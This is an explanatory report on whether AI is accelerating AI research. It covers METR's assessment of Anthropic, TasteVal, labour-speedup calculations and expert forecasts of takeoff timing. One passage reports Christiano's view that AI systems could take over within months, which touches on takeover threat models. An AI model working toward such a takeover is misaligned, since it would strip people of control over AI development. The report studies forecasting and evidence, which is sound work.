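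The problems are tidier than real research because each comes with a reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance. If the drops are real, they lower the trend's level more than its slope, because both multipliers fell by about half or a little more.

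Researchers also have to decide which problem to work on, and models look weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Other researchers would agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model that preferred a better but unfashionable idea would score lower.

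Jaffe and Sherburn then applied their trend to the feedback loop. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each index point raised research productivity by about 15%. The estimated increase was 9%, but that left out gains from choosing better experiments. On TasteVal, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 index points since December 2025, so each point makes experimental compute go roughly 15% further. In a company where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, this would make progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider for the value of better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

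These are naive extrapolations, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. They assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier research on thousands of chips as it does on small problems with a single chip. Putting the same assumption into the AI Futures Model raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone sustains an explosion from 51% to 88%. Until TasteVal, the model's builders had set that input by judgement, so even a rough measurement is useful.

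### Experiments on research itself

TasteVal gives everyone the same amount of compute. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed an experiment that would vary it. A company would randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and compare what they discovered. If researchers with a quarter of the usual compute found nearly as much as the others, labour could largely replace experiments, and σ would be high. If they found only a quarter as much, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Random assignment is essential because companies normally give the most compute to the most promising projects, so their ordinary records mix the effect of compute with the effect of the idea's quality.

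Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. This would help settle which of Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates of σ is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill's remaining proposal is to change the training data while holding the algorithm fixed, and the reverse, to find out how much of past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely. One reason might be that good data often comes from human experts, and running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't supply more human experts.

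Gundlach and colleagues carried out a small part of this programme in their scaling experiments. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns compute to researchers. Ho and Whitfill concede that the scale tests would eventually need to match the size of the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

One result from TasteVal comes close to what they wanted. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions before each experiment and to set conditions for stopping early. It used its chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, though the total cost rose 53%. σ describes this kind of substitution of thought for experiments. However, the interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

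A larger trial with AI agents would be affordable, since a hundred AI runs at $282 each cost about as much as three human runs. Agents could also be randomly assigned small compute budgets without the objections human participants might raise. Such a trial would measure how research by AI agents depends on compute, which is more relevant to a takeoff than how research by humans does.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

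Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the data analysis. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

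According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
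| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how uncertain METR was. Most of the spread in the second row comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

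Capability has no natural unit, so an acceleration factor depends on how the scale is set. The factor is the ratio of the slope after October 2025 to the slope before it. Stretching the whole scale multiplies both slopes by the same amount and leaves the ratio unchanged. But stretching only the upper part, where the recent models are, steepens only the recent slope. The spacing of the upper part depends on the assumption about difficulty, and more test results of the same kind would not remove this uncertainty.

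METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. The choice of starting period also matters, because if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their test scores. The scores gave evidence on whether progress had jumped once or was still running faster, which outsiders had been unable to determine. The public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models made a lasting speedup more plausible and raised the estimate from about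 1.7 to 1.9.

The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

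Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and the estimates of algorithmic progress that outsiders would need to calculate the returns to research.

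Other circumstances also affect how far to trust the result. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. These pressures would mostly discourage METR from embarrassing Anthropic, but it is unclear whether they would raise or lower an estimate of acceleration.

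Anthropic had publicly estimated in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An estimate that could be 1.3 or 3 cannot show whether the true speedup is above 2, so a safety rule that takes effect at 2 depends on somebody's judgement.

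### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, estimated in three steps that if progress has doubled, Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times faster.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add, so if training compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra progress has to come from software. For total progress to double, the pace of software progress must triple if software used to provide half of the total, or rise 2.5-fold if it provided two thirds. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

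Next she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that σ is 1. Research is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. With no extra compute, doubling research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the speed-up for the researchers is 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up would be roughly 10, but she calls this figure very uncertain.

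Cotra uses the figure to mean researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is a larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten does not do ten times the work of one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring, however many people it added.

Each step amplifies errors in the one before. If software used to provide half of progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.6 to 5 for software and 2.6 to 25 for labour, even before the last step. The answer also depends on σ:

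| σ | Labour speed-up needed to double software progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

The equal weights are also a choice. If the weights matched compute's two-thirds share of research spending, the speed-up would be 8 to 27, the cube of the software factor instead of the square.

Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough check of the last step. They have software efficiency tripling every year, with returns to research of 1. If software progress has run at double that pace for six months, software has become 3 times as efficient, instead of 1.7 times at the old pace. With returns of 1, the next improvement is then 1.7 times as hard to find as it would otherwise have been, so it takes 1.7 times as much research and therefore 3 times as much labour. This raises the speed-up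 needed from 4 to 12. At triple the old pace, it rises from 9 to 81. If the faster pace has lasted only three months, the speed-up needed is 7 at double the old pace and 27 at triple. A tenfold speed-up is possible on these assumptions, but it is near the low end of the range they imply.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI could choose better experiments, which would work like extra compute because each hour of chip time would yield more. Doubling the value of every chip-hour would cut the labour speed-up in the second step from between 4 and 9 to between 2 and 4.5. TasteVal shows that a gain of this size is possible relative to an unaided expert, but not how much a strong team gains by adding the model's judgement to its own.

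### Twelve times faster, by emoji

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. The average was about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure of 10.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because her method can yield almost any figure from 3 to 80. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If Anthropic's staff misjudge their speed as badly as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the true figure would be 8, which would still fit. The larger problem is that it is unclear what people mean by their answers. Someone who now tests ten ideas a week instead of one may well feel ten times as fast, but nine of those ideas may not have been worth a day's work before, and each test still has to wait for a chip.

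Anthropic's earlier surveys drew similar objections. METR (2026) reviewed one in the company's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". When the company reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. It also urged Anthropic to publish its leading researchers' own views on the speed-up, with their reasons.

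Records of work don't rely on people's perceptions of their own productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone speed up individual researchers by a factor of more than 2. The research gain is much smaller than the increase in code because coding is only part of research. If coding has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work (σ) is 1, the gain is the cube root of 8, which is 2. The gain may be smaller still if AI writes longer programs for the same job. METR also found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the automated tests on a well-known coding benchmark.

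Large speed-ups should eventually produce more discoveries that outsiders can see. METR's *Notes* describe how Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in August 2026, in public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can check such series, and they don't depend on how fast people feel they are working. But they are a poor match for Cotra's tenfold figure. A count gives the same weight to a security flaw found in an afternoon as to one that took a year to find, and it misses whatever a company doesn't publish. The public series could therefore rise much faster or much more slowly than progress at Anthropic.

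### When labour becomes abundant

METR estimates the current acceleration factor at Anthropic to be about 1.3 to 3. That range is wide, but every variant of the index analysis gave a figure above 1, whereas eighteen months earlier the best available trial had found that AI slowed people down.

The assessment is also weak evidence against a σ as low as 0.5. At that value, with labour and compute weighted equally, adding labour could at most double the pace of research, so AI labour could not have tripled the pace of software progress. The evidence is weak because the low end of METR's range is only a 1.6-fold speedup, which a σ of 0.5 allows. Anthropic may also have devoted more compute to experiments, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute.

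Higher values of σ are nearly impossible to tell apart now. With ten times the labour and the same compute, research rises 3.2-fold if σ is 1 and 2.7-fold if it is 0.8, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. With a thousand times the labour, it rises 32-fold and 8-fold respectively. A company could therefore see no sign of a compute shortage now and run into a severe one after automating its research. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is important for planning the next year, but it is much weaker evidence about a workforce a hundred times larger.

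The returns to research after full automation are even harder to measure, because people still do an essential part of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so the assessment does not show how research progresses on a fixed stock of chips. Many combinations of returns to research, AI's share of the work and compute supply would produce an acceleration factor of 2.

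Repeated measurements could distinguish between some of these combinations. If AI's share of the work and the acceleration factor both rise, the later links in the loop are not yet limiting the acceleration. If the share rises but the factor stays near 2, a shortage of something else is limiting it. METR would have to use the same index and starting period each time, and Anthropic would have to give it access again.

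## Expert forecasts and whether disagreement falls as evidence arrives

No measurement so far settles how fast an AI takeoff would be, so forecasts depend on how experts weigh the evidence. If the evidence is gradually narrowing the range of plausible speeds, experts who follow it should agree more over time and be surprised less. Climate researchers have asked since the 1990s how quickly this would happen for climate sensitivity.

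### What climate scientists expected to learn

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. They used expert elicitation, in which each expert gives a probability distribution in a private interview. Interviewers usually start with the extremes and ask how the true value could be more extreme still, so that experts anchor less on a best guess. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that all but one of the 16 largely agreed about climate sensitivity. They agreed much less about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, a closely related quantity. Sensitivity was more widely discussed, so some of the agreement may have come from the experts' familiarity with a published range.

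Interviewers can also ask experts how uncertain they expect to be in the future. Suppose an expert gives an event a 50% chance today. If she expects her estimate in five years to be between 45% and 55%, she expects to learn little. If she expects it to be either 10% or 90%, but doesn't know which, she expects to learn a lot. According to CCSP, most people find this kind of question hard to think about. Morgan and Keith concluded from their interviews that research was unlikely to reduce the overall uncertainty dramatically within a few decades.

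Fifteen years later, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 experts for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010). Ten of them put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C at more than 17%, higher than the IPCC's "likely" range implied. Even when told to assume the same moderate forcing up to 2050, some experts gave middle 50% ranges for warming that did not overlap. Most expected research over the next 20 years to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

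The 2020 synthesis came only halfway through those 20 years, so the experts were too pessimistic about the overall range, though not clearly about its upper end. They may have been thinking mainly of new data, which is easier to foresee than a new way of combining evidence.

### How long temperature records take to teach anything

In 1999 the economists David Kelly and Charles Kolstad simulated a policymaker who doesn't know one property of the climate, the heat capacity of the ocean, and revises her estimate each year using a new temperature reading. She needed about 90 years to learn its value.

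Because of the weather, it takes decades of temperature records to tell similar climate sensitivities apart. Two planets with sensitivities of 3 and 3.15 °C, a difference of 5%, would differ in temperature by only about 0.03 °C after the first degree of warming, according to the IPCC's 1990 figures for how warming lags behind forcing. Weather moves a single year's global average temperature by about 0.1 °C. Averaging over several years divides this noise by the square root of the number of years, so the gap would reach twice the remaining noise after about 45 years, or later if warm years come in clusters.

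Ruling out an extreme value is much quicker than finding the precise one. A planet with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C would be about 0.26 °C warmer than one with a sensitivity of 3 °C at the same stage, a gap large enough to distinguish from weather variation within a few years. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) centres its model on this difference in learning time. The policymaker in the model starts with an average estimate of 2.76 °C. She needs 50 to 100 years to estimate sensitivity to within 5%, but on average only about 17 years to become 99.9% sure that it is not in the upper tail, defined as 1.5 °C or more above the average estimate.

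Most of the value of learning comes from that second result, because people cut emissions partly to insure against the tail. In the model, uncertainty lowers the best level of emissions by 38% if the policymaker can never learn, but by only 19% if she can.

Real climate scientists have learned much less about the tail. In 2021 the IPCC's 90% range still reached 5 °C. Kelly and Tan calculated forcing from greenhouse gases alone, so their simulated world had no aerosols that could hide a high sensitivity. They cite a 2007 study by the economist Andrew Leach, who found that learning about sensitivity could take thousands of years if two numbers in the temperature equation were unknown instead of one. The predicted learning time therefore depends heavily on what the modeller treats as known.

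Future warming is easier to learn about than climate sensitivity, because a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing exactly what caused it. *Predicting future uncertainty constraints on global warming projections* treats climate model output as if it were observations. In that test, ordinary temperature records up to 2029 removed more than half of the uncertainty about warming in the 2040s.

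### Learning in the wrong direction

Models like these assume that evidence moves people toward the truth. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster argued in 2008 that it sometimes does the opposite, and called this negative learning: new information leads scientists to beliefs that move further from the right answer over time. (The term can also cover evidence that widens a range which had been too narrow, although in that case people's beliefs have improved.)

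One of their cases is the ozone layer. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. Chemists then measured the relevant reactions more accurately, and the estimate fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the springtime ozone over Antarctica had disappeared. The models had included only reactions between gases, but the worst destruction took place on the surfaces of cloud particles.

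Each new measurement was an improvement, but it went into a model that lacked the most important process. Someone watching the estimates fall and the ranges shrink would have thought the science was going well. More data can't correct an error of this kind, and may make people more confident in it. For example, if the pattern effect is as large as most climate scientists think, a researcher who ignored it would have grown more certain of an estimate of climate sensitivity that was too low.

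### What AI researchers disagree about

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

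The 25 researchers mostly agreed on the first steps, with 17 describing AI getting better at coding and then gradually taking over research. They disagreed about what would follow, largely by employer. Company researchers tended to see a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having or recognising good ideas, which many of them expected to be harder for AI.

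The reasons they gave for the split suggest that more evidence might not close it. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics said that a colleague who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies have investors to impress. People who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, which would keep the two groups' views apart even if everyone saw the same data. The groups may also see different data, because 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves.

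The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. The interviewers invited 182 people, and they found some participants by searching for papers on this subject and others through recommendations. The results are also arguments and counts rather than probability distributions like those climate experts gave, so repeating the interviews could not measure whether anyone's range had narrowed.

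Interviewing the same 25 researchers again would show whether they changed their minds when they had said they would. In 22 of the original interviews, researchers discussed what evidence would change their minds or what milestones to expect. Some of that evidence has since arrived, such as AI that makes original discoveries in mathematics. One researcher's milestone was AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, and whether one thinks that has happened depends on how far one trusts the polls of Anthropic's staff.

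Expectations have moved quickly. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, starts from the possibility that AI agents will match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends hold. By November 2026, some forecasters expected AI that replaces human researchers altogether to arrive within a few months.

### One team's forecasts over nineteen months

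The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often enough for outsiders to track how one team's uncertainty changes as evidence arrives. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

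The forecast dates moved earlier again in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the task length he thought AI would need from three years to one. This second change was a matter of judgement, and at one doubling every four months it makes the date about six months earlier.

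By August the forecast seemed to be settling. The dates had hardly changed, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were "somewhat more confident" because their evidence and modelling had improved. METR's report and the 1.7-fold speed-up came afterwards. Even under the team's most aggressive model, that speed-up had a probability of less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues responded by filtering the output of their model, which simulates many possible futures, each with its own values for the uncertain inputs. They left the model and its inputs unchanged and kept only the futures in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress in November 2026 matched their reading of METR's report. This applies Bayes' rule, because inputs that often lead to the observed result are kept more often than inputs that rarely do. But fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures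 would reach a speed-up of 1.7, so the new forecast depends on what those few have in common.

Among the futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the futures that match only the November figure. The team compared this method with several simpler ones.

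| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching November only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if a software explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |

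These dates are fairly close together, but several of the methods rely on data from the same company over the same few months, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The whole team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### A new centre, and perhaps the same spread

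Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher became at least a year earlier. In August he put half of his probability on the 28 months to the end of 2028, and by November he had put at least half on the 14 months to the end of 2027. The shorter span is not by itself evidence of narrowing, because the early half of any arrival forecast shrinks when the expected date comes closer, whether or not anyone understands the process better. Similarly, a passenger who learns that her bus is due in five minutes instead of twenty will give a smaller margin of error in minutes.

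Other signs suggest that the central estimate moved more than knowledge improved. The team's members share a model, yet the probabilities they give for white-collar automation before 2028 differ by up to 30 percentage points. Futures that matched the low or high end of METR's range would give quite different dates. Lifland and colleagues also reached no strong conclusion about why their model had failed. If the model's structure is wrong, filtering only selects the futures in which that structure happens to fit one observation.

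If METR's estimate holds up, the December revision was a case of negative learning. The team studied the question more closely, became less optimistic about early speed-ups from AI, and moved further from what METR later found. The earlier forecast hasn't yet been proved right, since 2027 may pass without superintelligence.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, changed direction in a similar way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that AI had not made the very fast progress he had thought possible for that year. On METR's tasks it was improving perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no large jumps. In 2026 he moved back toward expecting faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he had underestimated AI on software tasks whose results are easy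 to check. On those, AI could handle jobs about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he had expected only 4 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it could handle jobs only a half or a third as long as on METR's.

### The argument over the same months

In autumn 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast for superintelligence from "the better part of a decade" away to by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) bases much of the case on mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and two years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that AI systems still show little ability to ask profound questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want understanding,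 so a long list of proved conjectures is of limited use to them. An AI company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and it can benefit from many small improvements even if nobody understands why they work.

Patel gives the transformer as an example. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many discoveries are overlooked combinations of known ideas, a tireless system that has read everything should find them quickly. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

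Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The best argument for such a short timescale is that the acceleration reinforces itself and METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

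The writer and futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the gain formula, that means f is between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would speed up progress by at most 25%. He thinks companies may need better AI just to keep up their current pace, because further improvements take exponentially more resources. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration gives a much higher f of 0.6, but the feedback would still level off at that value.

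Naam wrote this before METR's report, and one of his arguments was that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. A weak feedback loop can still double the pace of progress for a while. If coding agents made researchers much more productive once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up and then slow again as the easy gains ran out. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are only some evidence against that.

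*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks AI does in ordinary work at OpenAI and Google with the lengths forecasters infer from capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths are 33 times the measured lengths for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Those in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times the measured lengths for both companies. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

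Patel and Naam may both be describing the same models correctly. Greenblatt estimates that the jobs AI can handle are 40 to 60 times as long when the results are cheap to check as they are for typical tasks inside an AI company. Much therefore depends on which kind of task limits AI research. Patel has a good case that a training recipe can be scored, as a proof can be checked. But checking a proof costs very little, while testing a recipe requires training a model, and some improvements show up only in large, expensive runs. Naam's measurements cover many kinds of work, including much that may not matter for AI progress, and a company can reorganise its research around tasks that AI does well.

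The two sides have not moved closer since September, and the gap between them has probably grown. Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures team all moved to earlier dates or gave very early ones, while Naam kept his position. The agreement on the fast side is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because its members were largely reacting to the same METR report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working through much of his essay with him. Mowshowitz accepts most of the same evidence but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thinks some people are now overreacting, and that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own acceleration.

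Even perfect agreement about the technology would leave the dates uncertain, because governments and companies can slow development. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks predictions about AI are becoming less precise for this reason. He cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of its technical forecasts came true, but most of its forecasts about politics and culture did not. The AI Futures team assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows development, but it is urging companies and governments to do so.

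## Whether the AI evidence can be combined as the climate evidence was

The 2020 climate synthesis multiplied likelihoods from process studies, thermometer records and ancient climates. To do the same for takeoff, researchers would need one agreed quantity to estimate, several lines of evidence about it, and a likelihood for each line. They would also need to allow for the chance that their model is wrong. They could attempt this today, but the range would stay wide, mainly because the lines of evidence about AI are less independent than they look.

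### Choosing the quantity

Climate scientists argued for forty years about the value of climate sensitivity, but they largely agreed on its definition. AI researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure. Ord notes that many models of an intelligence explosion track the efficiency of AI, so they describe an explosion in the supply of labour, and that there is no agreed way to measure intelligence itself. According to METR, people also use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, some for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous.

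The returns to research, r, are the most popular candidate, but researchers have estimated r for training models and not for running them. Tadepalli's model also requires the returns to capability as well as to efficiency.

The strength of the whole feedback loop, f, would be a better choice, because it does not depend on the scale used for capability. Cunningham and colleagues write that estimating f and forecasting when it might pass 1 is arguably the most important measurement in the field. But every estimate of f would need a date, because f rises as AI takes over more of the research.

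### Links and lines

Each line of climate evidence produced an estimate of climate sensitivity as a whole, but most AI evidence covers only one of the three links that multiply to give f. Records of past research bear on r, scaling studies on how capability responds to efficiency, and productivity surveys on how research responds to capability.

Three independent estimates of the same quantity, each with an error of 20%, combine into one with an error of about 12%, whereas three links with errors of 20% multiply into a product with an error of about 35%. More studies of each link would help, but a second estimate of the whole loop would also show whether the links had been put together correctly. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest to an estimate of the whole loop, but it covers only one company over a few months.

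### What independence is worth

Even several estimates of the same quantity help much less if they share errors. If n equally good estimates each have a standard error s, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average has a standard error of

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

The table shows how much averaging reduces the error.

| Number of estimates | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
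|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 68% | 39% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% | 23% |

Three independent estimates are therefore worth more than any number of estimates whose errors correlate at 0.6.

Tadepalli's estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Adding two equally precise estimates with the same central value would narrow the interval to between 0.65 and 1.76 if all three were independent, but only to between 0.51 and 2.24 if their errors correlated at 0.6. Both intervals include the threshold of 1, and because the central value is so close to it, excluding 1 would take about 160 independent estimates. A synthesis could realistically rule out values such as 0.5 or 2, much as the climate synthesis ruled out the ends of its range, but it could not establish whether r is above 1 unless the true value is well above or below 1.

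### What the AI estimates share

Nobody has measured the correlation between the AI estimates, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

The AI studies draw on the same few companies. Whitfill and Wu had data from four of them, and the best evidence on productivity comes from Anthropic's staff. The studies also share a measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues used it to calibrate their loop, METR used Anthropic's version of it, and TasteVal's results enter the loop through it. Nearly all the studies interpret their data with the same growth equation.

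Some also reuse the same numbers from Epoch's 2024 work. Forethought contrasts its own estimate, one of these, with the method behind *AI 2027*, which relied less on r and more on judging how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. A synthesis needs methods with different weaknesses, and this one has them, but it replaces data with judgement.

The AI studies also share authors. Anson Ho helped write Epoch's estimates for six fields and the study behind its capability index, and he and Parker Whitfill wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Whitfill also worked on the Whitfill and Wu study and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. This overlap is understandable in a small field, but the climate synthesis brought together specialists from fields that had long distrusted one another's methods, so they were more likely to notice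 one another's mistakes.

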